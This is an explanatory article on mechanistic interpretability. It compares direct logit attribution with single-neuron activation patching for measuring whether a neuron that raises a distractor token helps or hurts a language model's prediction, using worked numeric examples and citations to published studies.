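# Finding neurons that raise distractor tokens: direct logit attribution compared with neuron-level activation patching

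## What does it mean to say that a neuron raises a distractor token?

Direct logit attribution and activation patching both measure how much one part of a language model contributes to the model's prediction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a neural network performs, apply both methods to parts as small as a single neuron. Direct logit attribution calculates the neuron's contribution from its weights and current level of activity. Activation patching changes that level, reruns the rest of the model and compares the predictions. The two results can differ, and when a neuron raises a wrong candidate for the next word along with the right one, they can even have opposite signs, so that the neuron looks harmful by one method and helpful by the other.

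### From tokens to logits

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next token. It computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

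*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". "Rome" is the correct token, and "Paris" can serve as the distractor token, a specific wrong token that competes with the correct one. The margin, which most papers call the logit difference, is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of the distractor. A margin of 1 means the correct token is about 2.7 times as probable as the distractor, and a negative margin means the distractor is more probable.

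Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector of numbers at each token position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector learned in training, and then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Both take the residual stream as input and add their output to it, so the final stream is the sum of the embedding and all these outputs. The model then rescales the final stream (the final normalization) and takes its dot product with each vector in the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for each vocabulary token. These dot products are the logits.

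Each neuron in an MLP layer computes a single number from the residual stream, its activation, which varies with the text. Its output weights are a fixed vector as long as the residual stream. The neuron multiplies this vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream. The layer's output is the sum of what all its neurons add. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) set out this decomposition in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. The 12-layer version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that many of these studies use, has 3,072 neurons in each layer, a residual stream of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

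### Why one neuron raises several tokens

Because the final residual stream is a sum, each neuron adds its own contribution to each logit. This contribution is the neuron's activation multiplied by a score for the token, which is the dot product of the neuron's output weights with the token's unembedding vector. Direct logit attribution starts from this contribution. The scores are fixed once training ends, so a higher activation scales up the neuron's contributions to all logits by the same factor and doesn't change the ratios between them.

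A neuron has a score for each of the 50,257 tokens, and the high scores often fall on related words. Geva and colleagues sampled ten neurons per layer and asked graduate students to look for patterns among each neuron's 30 top-scoring tokens. The top tokens of one GPT-2 neuron included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi"; those of another included "kg", "percent", "yards", "pounds" and "hours". If the correct token is "tea" and the distractor is "coffee", the first neuron raises both, because both are among its top-scoring tokens.

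Other neurons raise tokens that have nothing obvious in common. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it has several unrelated roles. In GPT-2, the annotators found an average of 1.1 concepts per neuron, but these covered only 37% of the top tokens (compared with 16% for random vectors). Geva and colleagues think the annotators missed many patterns because the task is hard for people, so the remaining 63% is not necessarily noise.

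One reason to expect such overlap is that a model has far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below have about 100 times as many. These neurons cannot all have output directions of their own, and the resulting overlap is called superposition. Token vectors in the unembedding also overlap. GPT-2 has 50,257 of them in 768 dimensions, so an output vector that raises one token will almost always move many others. It is therefore unremarkable on its own that a neuron raises some distractor.

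### Four things that "hurts" can mean

Suppose each unit of a neuron's activation adds 0.2 to the correct token's logit, 0.5 to the distractor's, and nothing to any other token's. Assume for now that no later layer responds to the neuron and that the final normalization scale stays the same. The neuron then raises both logits but lowers the correct token's margin over the distractor by 0.3 per unit. At an activation of 2, the correct token's logit rises by 0.4, the distractor's rises by 1.0, and the margin falls by 0.6.

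Someone who says that this neuron hurts the correct answer might mean any of four things:

- it raises the distractor's logit;
- it lowers the margin;
- it lowers the correct token's probability;
- it makes the model answer wrongly, in the sense that a wrong token ends up on top.

The neuron's output weights determine whether it raises the distractor's logit and whether it lowers the margin. Its effect on the distractor's probability and on the model's answer also depends on all the other logits. The table shows these effects for four hypothetical prompts, with the neuron's activation at 2 on each. The probability not assigned to the two tokens is spread thinly across the rest of the vocabulary.

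| Prompt | Correct / distractor without the neuron | Correct / distractor with the neuron | Correct token's probability | Top token with the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% / 40% | 39% / 56% | falls | distractor |
| B | 80% / 15% | 72% / 25% | falls | correct |
| C | 10% / 5% | 13% / 12% | rises | correct |
| D | 10% / 8% | 13% / 18% | rises | distractor |

On every prompt, the neuron raises the distractor's logit by 1.0 and lowers the margin by 0.6. On prompt A, it hurts in all four senses. On prompt C, the correct token becomes more probable and stays on top. On prompt D, the correct token also becomes more probable, but the distractor gains more and overtakes it, so the model gets the answer wrong.

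Because of the softmax, a small rise in activation increases a token's probability only if the token's score is above the probability-weighted average score over the vocabulary. For the invented neuron, the correct token therefore loses probability when the distractor holds more than 40% of the probability not on the correct token. A positive score raises a token's logit but not necessarily its probability, because the sum in the softmax also changes. Prompts A and B are counterexamples to Geva and colleagues' statement that a positive score increases a token's probability.

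A neuron that adds 0.7 to the correct token's logit and 0.5 to the distractor's raises the distractor but also widens the margin. A neuron that subtracts 0.3 from the correct token's logit and leaves the distractor's unchanged narrows the margin without raising any distractor. A component can also help by lowering the logits of wrong answers. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) give this as their reason for measuring the correct option's logit relative to the average over all the options. Probabilities may hide this effect. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice questions, notes that a suppressed option and an average one can both have probabilities close to zero even though their logits differ.

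The choice among these measures affects published results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on a factual recall task and scored the results by both probability and logit difference. More of the effect appeared at the last token of the subject's name when measured by probability. The paper's ratio for that token was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference when the researchers corrupted the prompt by swapping tokens, and 1.74 and 0.77 when they corrupted it with random noise.

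Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, and they trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. They argue that components add to logits, so a component gets roughly the same logit-difference score whatever the baseline. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is cruder still, because it gives full credit to the component that pushes the answer over the threshold and none to the others. The logit difference also ignores components that raise every plausible candidate equally, such as those that only signal that a name should come next. However, a change in the logit difference does not show which of the two logits moved, so both need checking. It is still the natural measure for a neuron that raises two competing tokens, and "hurts" without further qualification will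 mean that the neuron lowers the correct token's logit relative to the distractor's.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

So far nothing after the neuron has responded to it. In a real model, unless the neuron sits in the last layer, later heads and MLPs take in a residual stream that contains its output, and their own outputs change accordingly. The neuron's influence reaches the logits by two kinds of path:

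```
Direct:    neuron → residual stream → unembedding → logits
Indirect:  neuron → residual stream → later heads and MLPs
                  → residual stream → unembedding → logits
```

A neuron's total effect is the full change in the output when its activation is changed and everything after it recomputes. The direct effect is the part of that change that passes through no later head or MLP. To isolate it, one changes the neuron's activation while keeping every later component's output at its value from the unmodified run. The indirect effect is the part that passes through later heads or MLPs, and Poonia and Jain compute it by subtracting the direct effect from the total. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) define all three formally in *The Hydra Effect*. They show that projecting a component's output onto the unembedding, with the normalization scale fixed, approximates the direct effect,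 while ablation (overwriting the component's output with some other value) measures the total effect. They also note that a component at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the prediction at the last position, because only attention heads carry information across positions.

The direct effect can be a small part of the total effect. Poonia and Jain gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, exam questions under different assigned personas and swapped the outputs of whole MLP layers between runs. Swapping the outputs of early MLP layers changed the answers substantially, but only MLP layers near the end of the network had any direct effect.

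A neuron's contribution is the margin in the unmodified run minus the margin after the intervention, so a positive number means that the neuron helps. Suppose the invented neuron has an activation of 2 on a prompt where the unmodified margin is 1.0. Setting the activation to zero while the later layers stay frozen gives a margin of 1.6, so the direct contribution is 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6. If the later layers recompute and the margin becomes 0.7, the total contribution is 1.0 − 0.7 = +0.3. The indirect contribution is the total minus the direct, 0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.9, which is large enough that the neuron helps overall even though it hurts directly. McGrath and colleagues subtract in the other order, which makes a harmful component positive, so values that follow their convention appear below with the sign reversed.

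### The other meaning of "indirect effect"

The terms come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics where they have a different meaning. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, Pearl (2013) considers a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug's indirect effect is the part of its effect on the disease that comes from the aspirin. To define it, Pearl imagines withholding the drug from a patient but giving them the amount of aspirin they would have taken if treated.

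Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treat a neuron as the aspirin and the prompt as the drug. (Their neurons are single entries in a layer's representation of a word, not MLP neurons.) Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. The logarithm of such a ratio is the margin between "he" and "she". To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set one neuron to the value it takes under "man", and let the rest of the model run. This is activation patching of a single neuron, and the result includes everything the later layers do with the change.

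| Term | In interpretability papers that start from the component | In causal mediation analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Everything that follows from changing the neuron | Everything that follows from changing the prompt |
| Direct effect | What reaches the logits through no later head or MLP | What reaches the output without passing through the neuron |
| Indirect effect | What passes through later heads or MLPs | What passes through the neuron, by whatever route it goes on |

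The indirect effect through a neuron in mediation analysis is thus close to what the interpretability papers call the neuron's total effect. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) describe activation patching as an estimate of a component's "natural indirect effect". They subtract the patched result from the clean one, so a positive value means that the component helps. They caution that when the patch goes into a run on the clean prompt, part of the measured effect may be an interaction, which depends on the state of the rest of the model as well as on the component.

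A neuron in the last MLP layer has zero indirect effect in the interpretability sense, because no head or MLP comes after it. But in the sense used by Pearl and by Vig and colleagues, its indirect effect is everything it passes on from the prompt to the prediction.

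## What does a neuron's projection onto the vocabulary show?

Direct logit attribution (DLA) calculates a neuron's direct contribution to the margin. Researchers use it to list the tokens a neuron promotes in general and to score the neuron on a particular prompt. These two uses can lead to different conclusions about the same neuron.

### The formula

Let a be the neuron's activation, w its output weights, u_t the unembedding vector of token t, and s the scale by which the final normalization divides the residual stream. The final stream is the neuron's output, a × w, plus a vector r that holds everything else (the embedding, the heads and the other neurons). The logit of token t is then

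```
logit(t) = (a × w + r) · u_t / s
         = a × (w · u_t) / s  +  (r · u_t) / s
```

The first term on the second line is the neuron's direct contribution to the logit. (The normalization also multiplies each entry of the stream by a learned gain, and in some models it first subtracts the mean. Both steps are linear, so u_t can absorb them.) Subtracting the distractor's term from the correct token's gives the contribution to the margin:

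```
direct contribution = a × w · (u_correct − u_distractor) / s
```

For the invented neuron, w · u_correct is 0.2 and w · u_distractor is 0.5. At an activation of 3 and a scale of 1, it adds 0.6 to the correct token's logit and 1.5 to the distractor's, so it contributes −0.9 to the margin. Setting its activation to zero with everything else frozen would raise the margin by 0.9. The formula uses zero as its baseline. For any other baseline, the difference between the two activations replaces the activation in the formula, so against a baseline of 1 the neuron contributes (3 − 1) × (−0.3) = −0.6.

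*ACE* (2025), a paper on editing facts in language models, argues that each neuron's contribution to a logit is "strictly additive and independent of other neurons", but its proof leaves out the normalization. In a real model, s depends on the whole stream, so changing one neuron rescales the contributions of all the others. DLA freezes s at its value in the unmodified run, so the components' contributions add up exactly to the logit. However, a neuron's score then omits any effect the neuron has through changing s, which is most of the effect for some neurons in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024).

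The same linearity separates the direct part of the logits from the rest. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) applies the unembedding both to an attention head's output and to the output of all later computation, and calls the results the direct and indirect effects. The second result includes more than the head's influence, because later layers would write something to the residual stream even without the head.

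### One list for all prompts, one score for each

Dropping a and s from the formula leaves w · u_t, the neuron's fixed score for the token. Sorting the vocabulary by this score puts the tokens the neuron promotes at the top and those it suppresses at the bottom. Geva and colleagues' annotators found drinks and units of measurement in lists of this kind. A neuron's list is the same on every prompt, even when the neuron is inactive and contributes nothing.

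The activation-weighted score includes a and s again, so it applies to only one prompt and one token position. On a prompt where the invented neuron has an activation of 0.1, it contributes −0.03 to the margin, which is small compared with a margin of 1. A ranking by weights alone would put the neuron in the same place on this prompt as on one where it contributes −0.9.

A short list of top tokens also shows little of how the neuron affects a given pair of tokens. "Rome" and "Paris" may both rank thousands of places down, and the neuron can still change one's logit more than the other's. To find that difference, one has to compute w · (u_correct − u_distractor).

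The texts that activate a neuron strongly can also make it look more specific than it is. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested how easily a judge could tell a neuron's activating texts from others. For the strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features, the units of a sparse substitute trained to imitate an MLP layer. With texts from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the transcoder features' scores did. The neuron writes a multiple of the same vector on all these texts. If a neuron pushes "coffee" and activates strongly only on texts about drinks, it will therefore also push "coffee" a little on unrelated prompts that activate it weakly, where "coffee" can only be a distractor.

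### Negative activations reverse the list

In GPT-2, activations are either positive or only slightly negative (the activation function never goes below about −0.17), so the top of the list is a fair guide to what a neuron promotes when it is strongly active. Most recent models use gated MLPs, where this no longer holds. A gated neuron has two input vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write its activation as

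```
a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)
```

where x is the normalized residual stream before the MLP and Swish is a function that passes large positive values almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers. When the gate is open, the sign of w_in · x decides the sign of the activation. If it is strongly negative, the neuron subtracts its output weights from the stream instead of adding them, and the tokens at the bottom of its list are the ones it promotes.

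| Activation | Scale | Correct token | Distractor | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | +0.6 | +1.5 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 2 | +0.3 | +0.75 | −0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 1 | −0.6 | −1.5 | +0.9 |

The table gives the invented neuron's direct contributions under different conditions. At −3 it lowers both tokens' logits but lowers the distractor's more, so it helps. Someone who knew only its output weights could not tell which case applied.

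Gerstner and Schütze also point out that flipping the signs of w_in and the output weights together doesn't change what a gated neuron does, so which end of its token list counts as the top is arbitrary. Shabalin and Piotrowski count each gated neuron as two features, one that adds the output weights and one that subtracts them. The two respond to nearly orthogonal input directions, so there is no reason to expect them to share a subject. There is some independent support for counting two features per neuron. In one set of transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, a neuron that matched any transcoder feature typically matched two, one for each sign.

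Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google model, is an example of the reversal. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) found that its activation is +2.76 on computer code with comparison and negation operators, and −4.53 on a sentence containing "it wasn't until 1817". From its weights, they conclude that it promotes words such as "negative" and "positive" on the code, and "wasn't", "until" and "wait" on the sentence.

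### Centred logits and pairs

A neuron's raw contribution to a single token includes any shift common to all logits, which doesn't change the probabilities. If the invented neuron at activation 3 also added 2 to every logit, its contributions would be +2.6 and +3.5. There are two ways to remove this common shift.

McGrath and colleagues subtract the average over the whole vocabulary from each logit before measuring a component's contribution. The centred contribution measures how much the component raises a token relative to the average token. The difference between two tokens' contributions also cancels any shift shared by all tokens, but it measures how much the component favours one token over a particular competitor. For the invented neuron, the centred contributions are still about +0.6 for the correct token and +1.5 for the distractor, so the margin falls by 0.9. A researcher who looked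 only at the correct token's centred contribution would wrongly conclude that the neuron helps.

McGrath and colleagues also apply their measure to the token to which the model assigns the highest probability. When the model gets a prompt wrong and that token is the distractor, the neuron scores +1.5 for pushing the model toward the wrong answer.

Centred contributions are still worth reporting next to the margin, because a neuron's margin contribution of −0.9 could come from +0.6 to the correct token and +1.5 to the distractor, from −0.9 and 0, or from −1.5 and −0.6. The neuron raises the distractor only in the first case.

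### What the method does well

DLA needs one run of the model to record the activations and the scale, then one dot product per neuron. For a given pair of tokens, the dot products for all 36,864 neurons of the 12-layer GPT-2 take about 28 million multiplications, which is very little for a modern processor. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, as Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*.

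Projecting a neuron's weights onto the vocabulary doesn't require a prompt. In *Flash Interpretability*, Davies (2025) did this for all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B in under ten seconds. However, he projected each neuron's input vector, w_in, which reads from the residual stream and doesn't determine what the neuron writes. One neuron in layer 26 behaved as its label suggested: forcing it to large positive values raised the probability of "dog" after "My favourite animal is" to over 0.9. But a last-layer neuron that he had labelled "California" made "California" almost certain after "I live in" when he forced it to a large *negative* value.

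Davies calls this curious. The formula for a gated neuron allows at least two explanations. The output weights may point away from "California", or the gate may have been slightly negative on that prompt, which would flip the sign of the neuron's contribution. The first explanation would fit what Gerstner and Schütze found in all 12 models they examined. The median similarity between w_in and the output weights is positive in early layers and negative in the last ones, where many neurons weaken the direction they detect. To learn which tokens a neuron promotes, one has to project its output weights onto the vocabulary.

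DLA is exact for the direct path when the scale is frozen. It doesn't depend on a choice of corrupted prompt, and interactions between components don't affect it. But the direct path may not be the one that matters, especially in early layers, as Jantsch and colleagues note. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which translates trained transformers into short programs, argues that if an MLP affects the prediction mainly through a later attention head, its output should pass through the matrix that head applies to what it copies before going through the unembedding. Projecting the output straight onto the vocabulary reads a "side-effect" and can produce an illusory interpretation. The paper adds that many studies justify such projections only by how plausible the resulting tokens look.

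That criticism seems right when token lists are offered as explanations of what a neuron is for. It applies less to DLA as a measurement of the direct effect, since −0.9 is the correct direct contribution whatever else the neuron does. Some components also influence the prediction by changing which positions later heads attend to, and a list of output tokens would not describe that influence.

### Splitting a neuron's weights into channels

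Even where the direct path matters, a single list of tokens is hard to interpret when a neuron promotes several unrelated groups. Avrahamy and colleagues developed a method, ROTATE, to separate the groups using only the weights. It relies on kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest. A vector that promotes one coherent set of tokens should give those tokens extreme scores and leave the others near the average. Neurons that earlier work had tied to single concepts did have unusually high kurtosis. The median one ranked at the 90th percentile of randomly chosen neurons in Llama-2-7B and at the 95th in OLMo-7B.

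ROTATE starts from a neuron's weight vector and searches for a rotated version whose token scores have higher kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The result is called a "vocabulary channel". It then masks the tokens with the most extreme scores, so that the next search must find a different channel, and repeats this 50 times. Together the channels reconstruct the original vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The researchers tested 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

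To test the channels of a neuron's output weights, the researchers removed one channel from the weight vector and checked what the model could still decode. They gave the model a prompt in which each item repeats itself (cat → cat, 135 → 135, hello → hello), followed by a placeholder. At the input to the first layer, they replaced the placeholder's vector with the neuron's output weights, scaled up several hundred times to match the size of a token embedding. They then measured what share of the tokens the model generated were among the channel's top 50. Removing the channel cut that share by 87 to 90% on average. Removing a different channel of the same neuron raised it by 14 to 24%.

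This is good evidence that the channels pick out distinct parts of the vector, and that the model associates each part with the tokens ROTATE assigns to it. The averages make the separation look cleaner than it is, because the results for removing a different channel have standard deviations of 55 to 60 percentage points. The experiment also gives little evidence about what a neuron does on a prompt. The vector entered at the first layer rather than the neuron's own layer, at a size chosen to suit the decoder, and passed through the whole network. The experiment counted generated words rather than measuring a change in a logit. So the 87 to 90% is neither a direct nor a total contribution, and it does not validate the sign of any neuron's effect on a margin.

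The channels that Avrahamy and colleagues tested on ordinary text were those of the gate weights, which help determine when a neuron fires. Removing the gate channel that best matched a text brought the neuron's activation on that text close to zero, while removing another channel left it almost unchanged. Output channels are not selective in this way because, as the paper notes, they all contribute at once whenever the neuron fires.

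A neuron can only add its whole output vector, so if one channel promotes the correct token and another promotes the distractor, the margin depends on their sum. A channel's top tokens may not rank highly for the whole neuron. In a sample of 20 gate vectors, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens fell outside the top 200 of the vector's own list, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. If output weights behave the same way, the neuron directly promotes many of a channel's characteristic tokens only slightly or not at all. ROTATE can suggest why a neuron raises a distractor, but calculating the size of the effect requires the full output vector.

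### Large weights and useful neurons

Ranking neurons by their output weights can also miss the neurons that carry the information. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, found this in a two-layer transformer trained to classify elliptic curves by rank. A curve's rank is the number of independent infinite families of rational points it contains. The model receives 128 numbers derived from counting a curve's points modulo primes, and classifies the curve as rank 0 or rank 1 with about 99% accuracy. There are only two possible answers, so the distractor is always the other class.

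Konda compared two ways of choosing the most important of the 512 neurons in the last MLP layer for telling rank-0 curves from rank-1 curves. One was the Fisher score, the difference between a neuron's average activations on the two classes divided by the activations' typical spread. The other was the size of the neuron's weight on the logit difference, the equivalent of |w · (u_correct − u_distractor)|. He used AUROC to measure how well the chosen neurons separated the classes. AUROC is the probability that a random rank-0 curve scores higher than a random rank-1 curve, so 0.5 is chance.

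With 20 neurons, the Fisher ranking reached 0.992 and the ranking by weight reached 0.956. With one to five neurons, the ranking by weight stayed at chance, between 0.501 and 0.507. It jumped to 0.883 when neuron N199 was added. None of the ten neurons with the largest weights were in the top 100 by Fisher score.

Part of the explanation is that the weight doesn't reflect how the activation varies. A neuron with a weight of 1 and an activation of 2 on every curve always adds 2 to the logit difference, so it doesn't help tell the classes apart. A neuron with a weight of 0.2 that fires at 5 on rank-0 curves and at 0 on rank-1 curves separates the two classes by 1 in logit difference. DLA measures both contributions correctly, but a ranking by weight puts the uninformative neuron first.

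The comparison also favours the Fisher ranking, because Konda fitted a new classifier to the activations of the neurons selected by that ranking, while the neurons chosen by weight used the model's own weights. The gap between 0.992 and 0.956 therefore reflects both the choice of neurons and the choice of weights. Konda interprets the gap as a sign that the model makes poor use of its informative neurons. This may be right, but measuring how much of the gap comes from the weights would require testing the same neurons with both the new classifier and the model's own weights.

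Among the 20 neurons with the highest Fisher scores, 17 fire more on rank-0 curves and 3 fire more on rank-1 curves. For six of the 20, the sign of the weight disagrees with the firing pattern. Three of these fire more on rank-0 curves but push towards rank 1. The other three fire more on rank-1 curves but push towards rank 0, so they raise the wrong answer on those curves. This does little harm because the six have small weights, at most 0.27 in size compared with up to 0.83 for the others. Together the 20 neurons add an average of 9.71 towards rank 0 on rank-0 curves and only 1.19 on rank-1 curves, so the model predicts rank 1 when the push towards rank 0 is weak. Reversing the six signs to match the firing patterns barely changed the AUROC of the ranking by weight.

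N405, one of the six, has a weight of +0.19, which points towards rank 0, although a researcher who labelled neurons by when they fire would call it a rank-1 detector and expect it to support rank 1. Konda checked by ablating it, and on the curves where it fires, the logit of rank 0 minus that of rank 1 fell by 0.026 on average. N405 therefore does push towards rank 0, so on a rank-1 curve its contribution to the margin is negative. N405 is in the last MLP layer, so no later head or MLP could respond to the ablation.

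## What does patching a single neuron measure?

Activation patching replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on another prompt, reruns the rest of the model and measures the change in the margin. The result is the total effect of the replacement, so it depends on which other prompt the researcher chose. It includes the responses of later heads and MLPs, which most neurons, unlike N405, have and which may respond when the neuron's activation changes.

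### One patch, step by step

The clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and the counterfactual prompt, which many papers call the corrupted prompt, is "The Louvre is in". As before, "Rome" is the correct token and "Paris" is the distractor. Each unit of the invented neuron's activation adds 0.2 to the "Rome" logit and 0.5 to the "Paris" logit.

1. Use the same margin, "Rome" minus "Paris", for both prompts.
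2. Run the model on each prompt and record the margin and the neuron's activation at the last token. Suppose the activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 5 on the counterfactual, and the margins are 2.0 and −3.0.
3. Run the clean prompt again, and overwrite the neuron's 3 with 5 at that token.
4. Let the model recompute everything that comes after the neuron.
5. Subtract the new margin from 2.0 to get the neuron's contribution.

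In step 3, the other neurons in the same MLP layer keep their clean activations, because none of them receives this neuron's output. In step 4, the later heads and MLPs recompute their outputs at this token and any tokens after it. A neuron has a separate activation at every token, so a researcher has to decide whether to patch one position or all of them. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position has a counterpart in the other prompt.

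The counterfactual prompt determines what a patch can detect. The Louvre prompt changes the landmark but keeps the language and the type of question. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead find where the model stores the language of the prompt. Patching between a prompt that asks for the Colosseum's city and one that asks for its country would find the components that select which fact to recall. A neuron with the same activation on the original and counterfactual prompts scores zero, however much it adds to the logits.

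### The baseline can reverse the sign

At an activation of 3, direct logit attribution gives the invented neuron a contribution of −0.9. Suppose again that no later layer responds to the neuron and that the normalization scale stays at 1. Raising the activation to 5 changes the neuron's direct contribution to −1.5, so the margin falls from 2.0 to 1.4. Patching therefore gives a contribution of 2.0 − 1.4 = +0.6. The two methods give contributions of opposite sign even though no later layer responds to the neuron.

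Both numbers are correct. The neuron's output lowers the margin by 0.9 compared with no output, but raises it by 0.6 compared with what the neuron would add if it fired as strongly as it does for the Louvre. The drop in activation from 5 to 3 is part of how the model distinguishes the two landmarks, and it favours "Rome". The −0.9 is the relevant number for deciding whether to delete the neuron, and the +0.6 is the relevant one for explaining why the model answers the two prompts differently.

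As long as only the direct path matters, the contribution is (3 − replacement) × (−0.3), and its sign depends on whether the replacement is below or above 3:

| Replacement activation | Possible source | Margin after the intervention | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Zero ablation | 2.9 | −0.9 |
| 1 | Average over a corpus | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 | A prompt with the same activation | 2.0 | 0 |
| 5 | The Louvre prompt | 1.4 | +0.6 |

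Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all such replacements on a single scale:

```
dose = 2 × (midpoint − replacement) / (counterfactual − clean)
```

The midpoint is halfway between the clean and counterfactual activations. The clean activation always has a dose of +1 and the counterfactual a dose of −1. For the invented neuron the midpoint is 4, so zero ablation has a dose of +4 and the corpus average a dose of +3. The signs differ because both of these move the neuron away from its counterfactual activation, while the patch moves it towards that activation.

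Researchers who use zero or mean ablation don't choose the dose, which varies between prompt pairs. Ahmad and colleagues calculated doses for a few neurons that carry much of the true-or-false verdict in four language models. Mean ablation fell near the midpoint on average because their data contained equal numbers of true and false statements. For individual pairs it could be far from the midpoint, especially when a neuron's two activations were close together, which made the formula's divisor small.

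### What zero, mean and resample ablation measure

Zero ablation removes the neuron's whole output, while mean ablation removes only the difference from its average output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) draws this distinction for attention heads. If the invented neuron's average activation over the corpus is 1, its −0.9 splits into −0.3 from its average output and −0.6 from firing 2 units above average, and mean ablation measures only the −0.6.

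Resample ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen prompt, usually many times over, and averages the results. Suppose the invented neuron's activation is 0 on four prompts out of five and 5 on the fifth, so its average is 1, as before. Four draws out of five give a contribution of −0.9 and the fifth gives +0.6, so the average contribution is −0.6, the same as under mean ablation. The two methods agree here because the direct path is linear. They can differ when later layers respond nonlinearly, because averaging the activations before measuring the effect can then give a different result from averaging the measured effects. Averaging can also hide changes in the contribution's sign from draw to draw.

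Researchers don't agree on what should replace the original activation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that some well-known studies add random noise to a component while others set it to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, because an activation of zero has no special meaning. They generally prefer values from a matched counterfactual prompt, which tend to keep the model closer to its normal states. *Thinking Sparks!* found that the forms of mean ablation it could run often barely distinguished between groups of heads, so it used zero ablation and treated a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

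Zero and mean ablation should differ most when average activations are far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) provides some evidence for this. The paper measures how much accuracy falls when each method is applied to the 1% of units most closely tied to each grammatical phenomenon. In five models with average activations close to zero, the drops under the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where averages were often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Mean ablation was also not very selective in these tests. Ablating the selected units lowered performance by 7.88% on average, compared with 5.82% for randomly chosen units.

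The main conclusions of studies that ablate large sets of neurons have been more robust to the choice of ablation method. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) used counterfactual values for its main analysis, then repeated it with zero and mean ablation in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Ablating a domain's own neurons lowered accuracy more than ablating neurons across domains, in every domain and with all three methods. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) zeroed sets of neurons across six tasks and five models. Ablating a task's own set did far more damage than ablating another task's, and their conclusions held under mean ablation.

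This supports claims about which neurons matter to a task. It is much weaker evidence about whether each neuron helps or hurts, because these experiments measured the accuracy of a model with many neurons ablated at once. Some neurons in a set could switch from helping to hurting under a different baseline without changing the overall result.

### Patching in the other direction

Researchers can also insert the clean activation into the counterfactual run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and they call inserting a counterfactual activation into the clean run noising. In both cases, subtracting the margin with the counterfactual activation from the margin with the clean activation gives a helpful neuron a positive score.

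Inserting the invented neuron's clean activation of 3 into the Louvre run raises the margin from −3.0 to −2.4, so the contribution is again +0.6. Many papers divide this change by the gap between the margins of the two unpatched runs. Here the gap is 2.0 − (−3.0) = 5.0, so the patch recovers 12% of it.

The two directions agree only because the neuron's effect is the same in both runs. If the normalization scale were 2 on the Louvre prompt, the same change in activation would raise the margin by only 0.3. Later layers can create much larger differences. Suppose a later neuron adds 1 to the margin depending on the activations of two earlier neurons, A and B. The table shows A's score in each direction:

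| The later neuron fires when | Patching A into the clean run | Patching A into the counterfactual run |
|---|---|---|
| both A and B have their clean activations | +1 | 0 |
| at least one of them has its clean activation | 0 | +1 |

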